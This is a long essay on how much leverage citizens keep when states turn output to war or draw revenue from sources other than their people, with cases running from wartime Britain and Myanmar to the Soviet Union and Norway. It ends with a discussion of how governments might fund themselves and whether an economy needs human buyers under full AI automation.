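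## What happened to citizens' leverage when states turned output to war and state projects?

Governments that turned their economies over to war or heavy industry did not need households to buy the output, and some were glad when households bought less. The main limit on these governments was their need for people to work and fight.

### A government that wanted people to buy less

In *How to Pay for the War*, Keynes (1940) proposed a way to make British households spend less. He expected the war to push the economy to full capacity, with the government wanting everything the country could make beyond a limited amount for civilians. He told the public that "the size of the cake is fixed", so people who earned and spent more would only push up prices.

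He estimated that output could rise by £825 million a year at pre-war prices, and that Britain could find another £800 million by cutting investment and running down its foreign assets. The government would need an extra £1,850 million, so households would have to consume £225 million less while earning £825 million more. Something had to stop them from spending the difference of £1,050 million.

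If the government did nothing, shops would run short and prices would rise until they absorbed people's excess money. Keynes preferred to take about half of it in new taxes and defer the rest. Under his scheme in *How to Pay for the War*, part of each person's income would go into a blocked savings account earning 2.5% interest. The government would release the savings in the first slump after the war, when factories would lack customers and extra spending would create jobs.

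A consumer strike in Britain in 1940 would have helped the government. Keynes wrote that any further saving on personal consumption would either leave more for other consumers or let the country fight harder. The University of Warwick's *Case study 2* describes an official leaflet from November 1939 that urged people to lend their spare money to the nation rather than spend it on luxuries.

Toye (1999), in *Keynes, the Labour Movement, and "How to Pay for the War"*, argues that Keynes saw the support of organised workers as essential to his plan's acceptance and developed the plan partly to win it. The final version added family allowances, a cheap ration of necessities and a postwar tax on wealth. Workers had leverage because their unions could strike or demand higher wages, while refusing to buy would have given them none at the time. The government relied mainly on taxes, rationing and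 voluntary saving in the end. In its 1941 budget, it adopted a small version of deferred pay, promising to repay part of people's income tax after the war.

### How the United States took over its factories

American factories made about 3.8 million cars in 1941 and 139 in 1943. The government's first tool was procurement. It ordered tanks, ships and aircraft, and it financed two-thirds of the investment in manufacturing plant and equipment between mid-1940 and mid-1945 (Higgs 1992, *Wartime Prosperity?*). Carmakers lost almost all their household customers for new cars, but government orders kept General Motors profitable in every year of the war.

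The US government told companies what they could make so that it would not have to bid against households for steel and labour. The War Production Board stopped civilian car production in February 1942 and controlled who received steel, copper and aluminium, so a company that wanted to keep serving households could not get the metal.

Wages were rising while there was less to buy, which would normally have driven prices up. The government set maximum prices for most goods in the spring of 1942. Goods sell out quickly when their prices cannot rise, so the government also rationed petrol, tyres, sugar, meat and other goods. Shoppers needed coupons as well as money, and the coupons limited how much each household could buy.

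The last tool was forced saving. Households saved about a quarter of their after-tax income in 1943 and 1944, and put much of those savings into government bonds. The law did not require them to, but they had few other uses for the money. The government got the output immediately and had to repay households later. Someone who joined a consumer strike would have saved even more, and the government could have borrowed those savings too.

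Higgs, an economic historian, disputes the view of many historians that these years were prosperous. In the standard figures he reproduces, output rose by 52% between 1941 and 1944, but household consumption rose by only 5%. He argues that even this rise is an illusion, because official price indexes missed black markets, falling quality and goods that had disappeared from the shops. Using a different price index, he calculates that consumption per person fell by more than 6% between 1941 and 1943.

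That estimate depends heavily on the choice of index. Higgs used one that covers the whole economy rather than consumer goods alone, which he admits is risky. He also counts soldiers in the population, and the number of civilians fell by nearly five million, so the average civilian did better than his figure suggests. But households received very little of the extra output on either set of figures, and they worked longer hours. The average working week in manufacturing rose from 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944.

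Private investors also replaced their capital more slowly than it wore out. Higgs (2004), in *Wartime Socialization of Investment*, reports that from 1942 to 1945 net private investment was minus $6.2 billion, while net government investment was $99.4 billion.

### Germany and the cars that savers never received

Nazi Germany made a similar change in peacetime. Military spending rose from under 2% of national income in 1933 to between 17% and 20% in 1938, while the share going to private consumption fell from about 80% to 59%. Living standards did not collapse, because Germany began with some six million unemployed. Rearmament put idle people and factories to work, so total consumption could grow even as its share shrank. The government had to start choosing between weapons and consumer goods around 1936, when the idle capacity was running out.

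The Nazi regime held consumption down by abolishing independent trade unions, freezing wages near their Depression level and, in 1936, freezing prices. It also controlled imports, so it could favour iron ore over cotton or coffee. Keynes wrote in *How to Pay for the War* that Germany and Russia had long preferred shortages and queues to open inflation.

The Volkswagen savings scheme shows how little power these customers had. From 1938 Germans could pay at least five marks a week towards a family car, and about 340,000 people did. When the war began, the factory made military vehicles instead, and none of the savers received a car during the war. They had already paid, so they could not threaten to take their money elsewhere.

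The regime was more careful about food. In late 1935, when butter and meat ran short, it spent scarce foreign currency on imported fats, although the army wanted that money for raw materials. Nazi leaders believed that hunger and unrest at home had cost Germany the First World War. They worried about what hungry workers and soldiers might do, and hardly cared whether people bought enough.

### Soviet grain for foreign machines

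From 1928, Stalin's government directed production toward steel, machinery and, increasingly, weapons. Household consumption fell from about 80% of national product in 1928 to a little over half in 1937. Collective farms had to deliver grain to the state at very low prices, and the state sold bread to city dwellers for much more and kept the difference as tax. The state also pressed workers to buy bonds worth several weeks' wages each year.

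The Soviet government exported about five million tonnes of grain in 1930 and again in 1931, largely to pay for foreign machinery. Poor harvests and the seizure of grain from farmers then led to a famine that killed between five and nine million people in 1932 and 1933, many of them in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Exports fell to about 1.7 million tonnes in each of those years, still enough to provide more than nine million people with half a kilogram a day. Starving families could hardly buy anything, but their lost consumption put no pressure on the state to change course.

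Historians disagree about living standards over the whole decade. Abram Bergson, who reconstructed the Soviet national accounts, found that consumption per person hardly grew between 1928 and 1937. Robert Allen later revised those accounts and argued that consumption per person rose by roughly a fifth by the late 1930s, mainly because millions of people moved from farms to better-paid city jobs. His critics reply that he gives too much weight to recovery after the famine and to city dwellers. Anton Cheremukhin and colleagues compared the Soviet economy with a continuation of trends under the tsars, and estimated that Stalin's policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24% of their consumption between 1928 and 1940.

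Even if Allen is right, Soviet consumers had no more bargaining power than his critics suppose. Planners decided how much cloth and meat to produce, and a factory that met its plan did not suffer if shoppers disliked what it made. Workers had more influence. In April 1932, thousands of textile workers in the Ivanovo region went on strike after a ration cut. The police arrested their leaders, but the government sent more food to the region, and in May it lowered its grain targets and let farmers sell surplus produce at markets. Worries about the harvest also contributed to those reforms.

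### Famine in North Korea

North Korea's government survived an even longer collapse in consumption. Most people depended on the state for food, which it distributed largely through workplaces, so it controlled both their jobs and their meals. This distribution system began to fail in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union stopped supplying cheap oil and other goods. By widely used estimates, the famine that followed killed between 600,000 and one million people, or 3% to 5% of the population.

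The government kept one of the world's largest armies and gave it priority for food. As foreign food aid arrived, the government cut its commercial food imports, and in 1999 it bought about 40 fighter aircraft from Kazakhstan. There are no reliable figures for how consumption changed as a share of the economy.

Many North Koreans survived by trading in informal markets, which the government tolerated because it could no longer feed everyone. These markets made people less dependent on the state but gave them no way to make it change its priorities. The government depended far more on soldiers and on food and fuel from abroad than on anything its citizens bought.

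### Russia's attempt to pay for both

Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has tried to fight a long war without making most households poorer. Its military spending rose from 3.6% of GDP in 2021 to 7.5% in 2025 (Cooper, *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War*, 2026). The government planned a cut for 2026 but spent 30% more in the first half of the year than a year earlier. *Russian military spending soars, upending the Kremlin's budget plans* (Kluge, 2026) calculates that at that pace the year's total will exceed 9% of GDP. The government plans to spend 17.1 trillion roubles on defence in 2027, 27% more than originally budgeted (The Moscow Times, *Government Raises 2027 Military Spending by 27%, Budget Documents Show*, 2026).

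Russian households have kept their share of the economy. Household consumption was 52.6% of GDP in the third quarter of 2025, according to *SDDS Data* from Rosstat, the state statistics agency. That is slightly above the average since 1995, which TheGlobalEconomy's *Russia* puts at 51.5%. *Russian economy in 2025* (2026) reports that household demand grew by 20.1% between 2023 and 2025. The Warsaw research institute OSW warns that Russian statistics may be unreliable.

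Russians made these gains mainly because the state needed workers and soldiers, and they did not have to threaten to withhold consumption. Parviainen, in *War economy boosts life satisfaction for ethnic Russians*, explains that mobilisation and emigration made workers scarce, so civilian companies had to raise wages to compete with arms factories. GIS Reports' *Russia's economy faces years of low, but stable growth* describes how payments to soldiers and their families also raised consumption. Cooper reports that in 2025 regional governments set aside about half a trillion roubles for sign-up payments and as much again for the wounded and the families of the dead.

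The government has cut spending where people are less likely to notice. Cooper calculates that federal spending on civilian social policy was 28% lower in 2025 than in 2020, after inflation, and he thinks most Russians don't know this. The finance minister says that defence and social payments will come first in 2027. Kolyandr (2026), in *Russia's 2027 Budget*, takes this to include higher military pay and support for soldiers' families, so part of the protected spending goes to people the army needs.

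Political caution matters too. The Kyiv Independent's *Putin faces rising tensions as Russian economy weakens* describes an unwritten bargain in which Russians stayed out of politics as long as their living standards rose. By April 2026, Putin's approval rating had fallen to 65.6%, the lowest since before the invasion. It is unclear whether incomes have also started to fall. In August, The Moscow Times' *Russian Household Incomes Stall as Wartime Economy Loses Momentum* (2026) reported that real wages and disposable incomes were declining, but BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, found that real wages rose by about 4% over the year to the second quarter.

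Russians have become more careful shoppers. OSW estimates that retail sales probably fell in real terms in the first quarter of 2026, the same half-year in which military spending rose by 30%. The drop in shopping did not stop the state from spending more on the war, but it was not a consumer strike, since nobody organised it or made any demands.

Household saving may even have made the war easier to finance. To restrain inflation, Russia's central bank raised its main interest rate as high as 21%, which rewarded people for saving. BOFIT reports that household savings have increased and that Russian banks can still finance the government's borrowing. A family that puts off buying a car and deposits the money gives its bank more to lend to the state. Keynes wanted to make saving compulsory for much the same purpose.

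### How much output the states took

The changes in these shares can be compared for four of the countries.

| Country and years | Military share of the economy | Household consumption share |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1940 to 1944 | 2% to over 40% | 69% to 48% |
| Germany, 1933 to 1938 | Under 2% to 17–20% | About 80% to 59% |
| Soviet Union, 1928 to 1937 | Under 3% to 6–8% | About 80% to 53–55% |
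| Russia, 2021 to 2025 | 3.6% to 7.5% | About the same (51.5% average since 1995, 52.6% in late 2025) |

The figures for Germany and the Soviet Union are historians' estimates. Consumption's starting share of output in Germany was unusually high because investment had collapsed in the Depression. In the Soviet Union, investment took more of output than the army did.

The United States changed the most, although it was a democracy and most of its companies stayed private. A government can therefore replace household customers without being a dictatorship or owning the factories, but it needs a way to pay for the output and people willing to produce it.

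Foreign money can make it easier for a state to turn output to war. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, puts Ukraine's military spending in 2025 at 40% of GDP, about the same share as the United States spent in 1944. Ukraine could not sustain that without loans and grants from its allies, so it depends on foreign governments as well as its own citizens.

### Romania's squeeze and the fall of Ceaușescu

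Romania is the main counter-example, because its government cut consumption for most of a decade and then fell. In the early 1980s its communist ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, decided to pay off about $10 billion of foreign debt. The government exported food and fuel, cut imports, rationed bread, sugar and cooking oil, and left homes cold and dark in winter. It finished repaying in spring 1989.

In November 1987 thousands of workers in Brașov marched over pay cuts and food shortages and ransacked the Communist Party's local headquarters. The police crushed that protest. Another protest began in Timișoara in December 1989 and spread to Bucharest even though soldiers had killed demonstrators. On 22 December the army changed sides and Ceaușescu fled. A firing squad executed him three days later.

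The shortages helped turn Romanians against Ceaușescu, and his government fell when crowds filled the streets and soldiers stopped defending it. This is good evidence that depriving people of goods can endanger a government. But Romanians did not bring it down by refusing to buy, since the state had deliberately held down their purchases for years and earned foreign currency by exporting what they did not consume.

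Hunger alone does not explain the timing either. Communist governments had already fallen that autumn in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and the Soviet Union had made clear that it would not rescue them. North Koreans suffered far worse shortages a few years later, and their government kept control of its army.

### What these governments still needed from people

All these governments had to feed and motivate workers and soldiers. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, and households and the state each get 50. If the state cuts households to 40, and hungry, resentful workers then produce a fifth less, output falls to 80 and the state gets 40, 10 fewer than before. In a fully automated economy, output would stay at 100 however little people consumed, so the state would gain 10 units from the same cut.

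If machines did the work and kept order, citizens would have less influence than people did in these historical cases. Soviet leaders sent food to Ivanovo because they wanted the mills running, and Russian households earned more because the state was competing for their labour. Ceaușescu could not survive without his soldiers. A government that relied on machines instead would lose these reasons for restraint.

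The effect on living standards could be quite different. An automated economy might produce so much that feeding everyone well would take only a tiny part of its output. If households needed 50 units of output out of 10,000, a government would gain almost nothing by cutting them to 40. It might keep people comfortable because doing so took so little, or because it wanted to be popular, but people would still have no way to make it continue.

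None of these governments faced a large, organised consumer strike. The cases show that a state can do without much of its citizens' spending, but not how it would respond if millions of people withheld that spending and asked for something in return. A strike might also help people organise, which could worry a ruler even if he lost no tax revenue.

Wartime sacrifice also had public support that sacrifice for other state projects might lack, since most Americans wanted to defeat Germany and Japan. Americans could also still vote. In November 1942 the governing Democrats lost more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives, partly because voters were irritated by wartime controls. Citizens who kept the vote under full automation could likewise vote against a government whose controls they disliked.

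The American case also ended quickly. Higgs calculates that consumption per person rose 18% in 1946, as the government cancelled its orders and factories returned to civilian production. Private investment also rose sharply, according to VoxEU, although many Keynesian economists had expected a slump. Households had savings to spend, and carmakers were eager to sell to them again because the government had stopped ordering tanks. Customers regained their importance only after the state stopped competing with them for output. An automated state that kept finding uses for more machines, weapons or computing power might never stop competing with them.

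## Can a government fund itself without its citizens' wages or spending?

In a fully automated economy, a government could fund itself with taxes on AI companies, income from shares in them or newly created money. Unlike wartime governments, it would not have to draw on wages and workers' savings, and a consumer strike would barely reduce most of its income. Evidence from oil-rich countries suggests that independent revenue weakens citizens, but much less where they already control the government when the money arrives.

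### What governments live on now

Governments in rich countries depend mainly on their citizens' work and spending. Taxes averaged a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024 across the 38 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives this breakdown for 2023:

| Share of all tax revenue | OECD average | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
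| Personal income tax | 23.7% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Social security contributions | 25.5% | 23.5% | 22.2% |
| Taxes on goods and services | 31.3% | 16.6% | 23.0% |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% | 8.6% | 28.8% |
| Property taxes | 5.1% | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Other | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Wages are the largest source of personal income tax in all 29 countries that the OECD (2025) examined, though pensioners, investors and the self-employed pay it too. In 15 of those countries, wages supply 60% to 80% of the tax. If wages supply about 70% on average, taxes on work, including social security contributions, bring in roughly 42% of revenue.

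A consumer strike directly reduces only the revenue from taxes on goods and services. If households bought a tenth less for a year, the average OECD government would lose about 3% of its revenue, or 1% of GDP, which most could borrow. In a slack economy, the government would also lose tax on profits and wages. Governments of poorer countries are more exposed because, on average, they get over half of their tax revenue from goods and services, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*.

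### When to tax consumption and when to tax capital

Full automation would remove the taxes on work. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could raise from them as labour becomes less important:

**maximum revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)**

Here s is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly people cut back their work when the tax on it rises. A tax on wages can never raise more than workers earn, and in practice it raises less because high rates discourage work. If ε is 0.5, the most the tax can raise is 50% of output when the labour share is two-thirds, 9.5% when it is 10%, and about 1% when it is 1%.

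Korinek and Lockwood expect the change to come in two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of the output, and the best replacement for taxes on wages is a tax on consumption. A tax on the ordinary return to capital discourages saving, so people build fewer machines. A constant consumption tax avoids this because the rate is the same whether people spend this year or in ten years. It also reaches the owners of capital when they spend. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents, which are returns above what is needed to attract an investment, such as a monopolist's extra profits.

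By their arithmetic, the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5% to raise all its present revenue. A consumer strike would then be a bigger threat, because if American households cut their spending by a tenth, the government would lose 10% of its revenue instead of less than 2%. A country might choose this tax partly for that reason. But strikers who saved their money would still pay the tax when they spent it, and the government could stop paying those who lived on transfer income.

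In the second stage, AI systems also use most of the output, for instance to build more data centres, so a tax on what people buy would miss most of the economy's output. Korinek and Lockwood model this with a single AI entity that owns all the capital and spends part of its resources on its own goals. The government takes a share of the rest for people to consume, and the AI entity reinvests what remains. If the government takes a larger share, people can consume more now, but capital grows more slowly.

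In the simplest version, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's consumption compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the government should take 4% a year of both the capital and the year's profits. If 100 units of capital would grow to 120 without the tax, the government takes 4.8 units, or about a quarter of the growth. If people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time, the best rate in the same example is about 11%.

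People in this model live on what the government gives them. If they refused to consume it, the government would have more left to spend or reinvest. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government wants to make people as well off as possible, so their model doesn't explain why a government that needed nothing from its citizens would choose the rate that suited them.

### Tokens, shares and new money

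Governments have many other ways to tax AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options including taxes on data centres' electricity, on chips and on AI companies' revenue. The operator of a data centre that served only other companies or the army would pay the electricity tax whatever households bought.

A token tax is a charge on tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding it at the point of sale, so a 10% tax would add ten cents to a dollar's worth of tokens. Only final users would pay, because taxing businesses' use could discourage investment in AI. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the money, even if the AI company were based elsewhere.

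Such a tax would be hard to enforce, since an AI company could report fewer tokens than it sold. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the count. If that failed, the government would apply a standard charge for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model. They concede that only the audits would work today, and that companies running open models on their own machines could escape the tax.

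A consumer strike could reduce the revenue from this tax, but the tax would raise little anyway. A 10% tax on the roughly $7.8 billion that households paid OpenAI in 2025 would have raised $780 million, about 0.01% of what American governments collect.

A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in August 2026 would tax large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever was more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise with unemployment. The tax appears to cover sales to businesses as well as households. If it does, households could reduce only part of its revenue by buying less.

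A government can also own AI companies and fund itself from their profits. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would require the biggest AI companies to give half their shares to a public fund. The fund would pay dividends and finance housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

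Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as insurance, because the shares would pay the most if AI transformed the economy and revenue from taxes on work collapsed. A consumer strike could cut the dividends only to the extent that the companies relied on household customers. Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, would therefore be a safer source of dividends than OpenAI.

A government with its own currency can also create money and spend it, as long as there are goods to buy. If the economy is already at full capacity, the extra spending raises prices, and everyone who holds money loses some of its value to the government. Economists call this an inflation tax. If people hold money worth 10% of GDP and prices rise by 10%, the government gains about 1% of GDP.

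A consumer strike would help a government that funded itself by creating money, because prices would rise less. It would have helped Britain's government in 1940 for the same reason. To hurt such a government, people would have to get rid of its currency as fast as they could by buying goods or foreign money.

| Source of revenue | Could a consumer strike reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Yes, at least until the strikers spend their savings |
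| Token tax on final users | Yes, but it raises little |
| Taxes on AI companies' profits or capital | Only as far as the companies depend on sales to households |
| Public shares in AI companies | Only as far as the companies depend on sales to households |
| New money | No, and unspent savings make it easier to use |

### Why taxpayers who can escape get a voice

*A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien, 1985) explains why rulers gave taxpayers a say. European kings needed money for their wars. Land could not move, so a king could tax it without the owners' agreement. Merchants could hide their goods or trade elsewhere, so a king who wanted to tax them had to offer policies they liked. The two sides bargained in parliaments.

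In Bates and Lien's model, a ruler gives more weight to taxpayers' wishes when they can more easily move what he taxes out of his reach. Suppose a king wants to fight a war that the merchants oppose. If he fights, they move some of their business abroad, and the trade he can tax falls from 100 to 60. At a tax rate of 20%, he loses 8 in revenue, so he will drop the war if it is worth less than 8 to him. Landowners may hate the war just as much, but their land brings in the same tax whether or not he fights.

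Under full automation, the owners of AI companies would be the ones who could escape taxes by moving. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower taxes. If AI companies could do the same, governments would have to bargain with them, and their owners would gain the influence that workers had lost. Consumer strikers try to put their spending out of the government's reach, but this gives them influence only if the government taxes that spending and they can go without for long enough.

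Bates and Lien support their theory with examples from English and French history but do not test it. Kings also needed soldiers, so people may have gained some of their influence through military service.

### From oil states to AI states

If governments listen to people because they need their taxes, a government with another source of income should listen less. Writers on rentier states have made this argument about oil exporters since the economist Hossein Mahdavy applied the term to Iran in 1970. They also argue that such governments can keep taxes low and services generous, so people have less reason to demand a say in government.

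Drago applies the theory to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, an argument he later developed with Rudolf Laine. He writes that governments and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those in power. He thinks AI that replaces workers is more like oil than like a laptop, which still needs someone to use it. A few companies and states would control it and could earn money from it without anyone else's work. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would get no financial return from educating its citizens, so Drago and Laine expect it to stop. Oil states have a reason to train their people because their oil will run out or lose its market, which would not happen with AI.

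Drago suggests a warning sign that is not very reliable: government revenue starts to look like an oil state's, with more from companies and less from income taxes. Corporate tax averaged 17.3% of tax revenue across 135 countries and territories in 2023, up from 12.3% in 2000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026). That rise came before AI companies were earning much. Companies also supply 19.5% of tax revenue in Australia and 21.5% in Ireland, and both are healthy democracies.

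Rentier states do not always neglect their people either. Drago quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two dictatorships with similar resource income per person. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

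Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which gave Oman's ruler a reason to spend money on the public. This fits the second reason Drago gives for looking after people. It offers little reassurance about an automated economy, because machines that kept order could make a revolt hopeless.

### Does oil money weaken democracy?

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He tested whether a country's reliance on oil exports predicted its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10, after allowing for differences in income, religion and earlier scores. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than it would have without the oil. Ross found some evidence for three causes: low taxes and high spending reduced people's demands, oil paid for repression, and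 growth based on oil did little to move people into the jobs and education that elsewhere led them to press for democracy.

Oil exporters may also have been less democratic before they found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, accounted for this by tracking countries over time, using data going back to 1800. If Ross was right, countries should have become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Haber and Menaldo found no such effect in the long run, and some of their results linked greater reliance to more democracy.

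Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that such a long period hides the effect of the 1970s, when governments nationalised the oil industry. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil did make democracy less likely from about 1980. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on whether the government collects the money. A country that hardly taxed its large AI companies would then be in less danger of becoming a rentier state than one whose government funded itself from their profits.

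Oil production and exports are only a rough guide to what a government receives. In *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (2018), Wilson Prichard, Paola Salardi and Paul Segal used better data on governments' actual revenue since 1980 and found that governments relying more on non-tax revenue tended to be less democratic. This is a more direct test of the theory, but cause and effect could still run both ways, because a dictator who fears his citizens may prefer selling oil to taxing them.

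### Do people ask more of a government that taxes them?

Experiments can separate cause from effect because the researcher decides at random who faces a tax. In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Laura Paler (2013) studied 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district expecting a windfall from oil and gas. She led some to think of the district's budget as tax money and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and take political action against the district's leaders. Information about the district's spending also made people in the windfall group more concerned, so sharing such information may partly make up for the lack of taxation.

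Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) studies property tax collection in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent tax collectors to a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. In those neighbourhoods, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Residents there were also about five percentage points (31%) more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work. Since nearly nine in ten owners did not pay, being asked for the tax may have increased participation more than paying it did.

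Both experiments measured what citizens did, not whether the government gave them what they wanted. People also noticed the taxes in these experiments. Shoppers may hardly notice a consumption tax included in the price, and most people would not directly pay a tax on AI companies' profits.

### Norway still taxes its people

Norway is the obvious objection to the rentier theory. Oil companies found a huge field off its coast in 1969, and Norway is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. The state takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax and owns two-thirds of the largest company, Equinor. It saves its oil income in a fund worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 per Norwegian. Under a 2001 rule, governments should on average spend only the fund's expected return, now 3% a year. Parliament votes on the amount in each budget.

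Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. From the start, voters could decide what happened to the oil money without having to win that right from a government that was already rich.

The Norwegian government has also never stopped relying on taxes from its people. Personal income tax, social security contributions and taxes on goods and services came to about 28% of GDP in 2023, slightly above the OECD average of 27%. Norway's oil money comes on top of an ordinary tax system and is unsteady. The OECD reports that Norway's tax revenue fell by 1.4% of GDP in 2024, mainly because companies paid less.

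Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large independent income, but it is much weaker evidence about a government that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their work.

### Myanmar's boycott of its army

Myanmar is the closest recent case to a consumer strike against a government with its own income. The army overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021. Doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff went on strike, and millions of people stopped buying from the army or paying the state.

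Boycotters targeted the army's brands first. Two military conglomerates sold beer, cigarettes, mobile phone services and much else. Military units and current and former soldiers owned one of them, Myanma Economic Holdings, so a boycott could reduce their income directly. Shops and bars stopped selling Myanmar Beer, which had dominated the market, and customers left Mytel, a phone network partly owned by the army.

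Kirin, the Japanese company that owned just over half of the brewery, announced four days after the coup that it would end the partnership. That was too early for lost sales to be the reason, and human rights groups had been criticising the partnership for years. Kirin sold its stake to the brewery itself in January 2023, which left the army's conglomerate in control.

People also stopped buying tickets for the state lottery. The National Unity Government, a rival government formed by ousted politicians and their allies, started its own lottery to support officials who had lost their pay by going on strike.

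The refusal to pay electricity bills cost the state more. Many households kept using power without paying, which was easier because staff who read meters and collected payments had joined the strikes. The National Unity Government claimed that nearly everyone in Yangon and Mandalay, the two largest cities, was taking part and that the state had lost about $1 billion. The National Unity Government had a reason to exaggerate, and many people had also become too poor to pay.

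Using electricity without paying for it cost Myanmar's state more than an ordinary boycott would have, because the state lost the full price and still had to produce the electricity. It could end that loss by disconnecting people, and could even save money, because it sold electricity to households for less than it cost to produce. Soldiers began to accompany bill collectors and threatened to disconnect people who refused to pay, while resistance fighters attacked electricity offices. Many households in areas under army control started paying again.

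The boycotters could do nothing about the country's gas, because most of it was piped to Thailand and China. The state oil and gas company earned roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, at least as much as the claimed loss on electricity. The French company TotalEnergies left in 2022 under pressure from campaigners, but a Thai state-controlled company took over its gas field and production continued. European sanctions in 2022 and American restrictions in 2023 made it harder for the army to collect and use the money, but did not stop it from doing so.

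The army also raised money by selling jade and timber and by making exporters exchange some of their dollars at an official rate far below the market rate. From 2023 it required many migrant workers to send home a quarter of their wages through official channels. The central bank created money to cover the government's deficit. Inflation reached nearly 30% in 2023, and by 2025 the currency had lost about two-thirds of its market value.

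The World Bank estimated that Myanmar's economy shrank by 18% in the year to September 2021. The army protected its share of the smaller economy, and the published military budget for 2023–24 was about 50% higher than the year before. Its worst shortage was of soldiers, and it began conscripting young people in 2024 after losing large areas to armed groups from October 2023. It later recovered some of that territory with Chinese support, and its allied party won elections in December 2025 and January 2026 that excluded the main opposition.

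No one can separate the boycott's effect from those of the strikes, the pandemic, the war and the sanctions. But a very large refusal to buy and pay did not force the army to give up power, partly because gas sales and new money covered some of what it lost. AI revenue could resemble gas revenue, which requires few workers and comes mostly from buyers the boycotters cannot influence.

### Who controls the money when it arrives

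Norway and Myanmar both sell gas to foreigners. In Norway an elected parliament decides how to spend the money, while in Myanmar the army gained control of it by seizing the government. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019), in *The Heterogeneous Effect of Oil Discoveries on Democracy*, compared other countries that found oil, each with a weighted mix of similar countries that had not. Most became less democratic than their comparison mix, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

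Independent revenue therefore seems to strengthen whoever already controls the state. The effect Ross estimates, 1.5 points out of 10 for some of the countries most reliant on oil, is serious but would not by itself turn a secure democracy into a dictatorship. Full automation could weaken democracies more than oil has, because every oil state in these studies still needed soldiers and officials. A government that could replace them with machines could more easily ignore a parliament or a court.

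Citizens would have the most influence over how a government taxes or owns AI while it still relies on taxing their wages, which is why Irwin and colleagues argue for passing a token tax early. However, heavy taxes on AI companies would also give the government the kind of independent income that rentier theory warns about. The danger would depend on whether elected representatives could still stop the government from spending it.

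## Does an automated economy need human buyers?

A government that depends on taxes from AI companies needs those companies to keep earning, and they earn only if somebody buys what they produce. In principle the buyer could be another automated company or the state, so an automated economy could keep growing while people bought almost nothing. The American economy of 2026 is far from that point, because households still do most of the buying, and the investors who pay for data centres expect to get their money back from sales that eventually depend on people buying things.

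### The last worker

In the 1890s, Russian Marxists debated whether capitalism could keep expanding if workers stayed too poor to buy what they made. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, argued that it could, because factories also buy from each other. He later imagined an extreme case in which machines had replaced every worker but one, who "would keep the entire colossus of machines in motion". In his scenario, the owners could live in luxury on the output. If they preferred to reinvest it, industry would keep using coal and iron to produce more coal and iron until the minerals ran out.

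The Soviet politician and theorist Nikolai Bukharin quoted this passage to attack it in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925). He argued that Tugan-Baranovsky's scenario could work in one of two ways. If the coal and iron are used only to make more coal and iron, production has nothing to do with human needs, and the last worker might as well "spit at the ceiling all day long". But if some of the coal and iron goes to textile mills, railways and breweries, those industries would produce a huge quantity of consumer goods, and the economy would crash if nobody could buy them.

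The closed circle could continue even if it is pointless. Bukharin conceded that general overproduction would be impossible there, because too much iron would mean too little coal. The circle is pointless for people who want shirts and beer, but an owner who wants to be richer than his rivals has a reason to keep it going, and so does a state that wants steel for tanks or the prestige of a space programme. Stalin's government, for example, put steel ahead of cloth for years.

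His second option is also less of a threat to an automated economy. The crash happens only if owners build textile mills for customers who cannot pay, and owners who foresaw this could build something else. Bukharin also argued that growth in heavy industry always creates some demand for consumer goods, because digging more coal requires more miners, who need food and clothes. That was a good argument in 1925, but it fails once machines do the mining.

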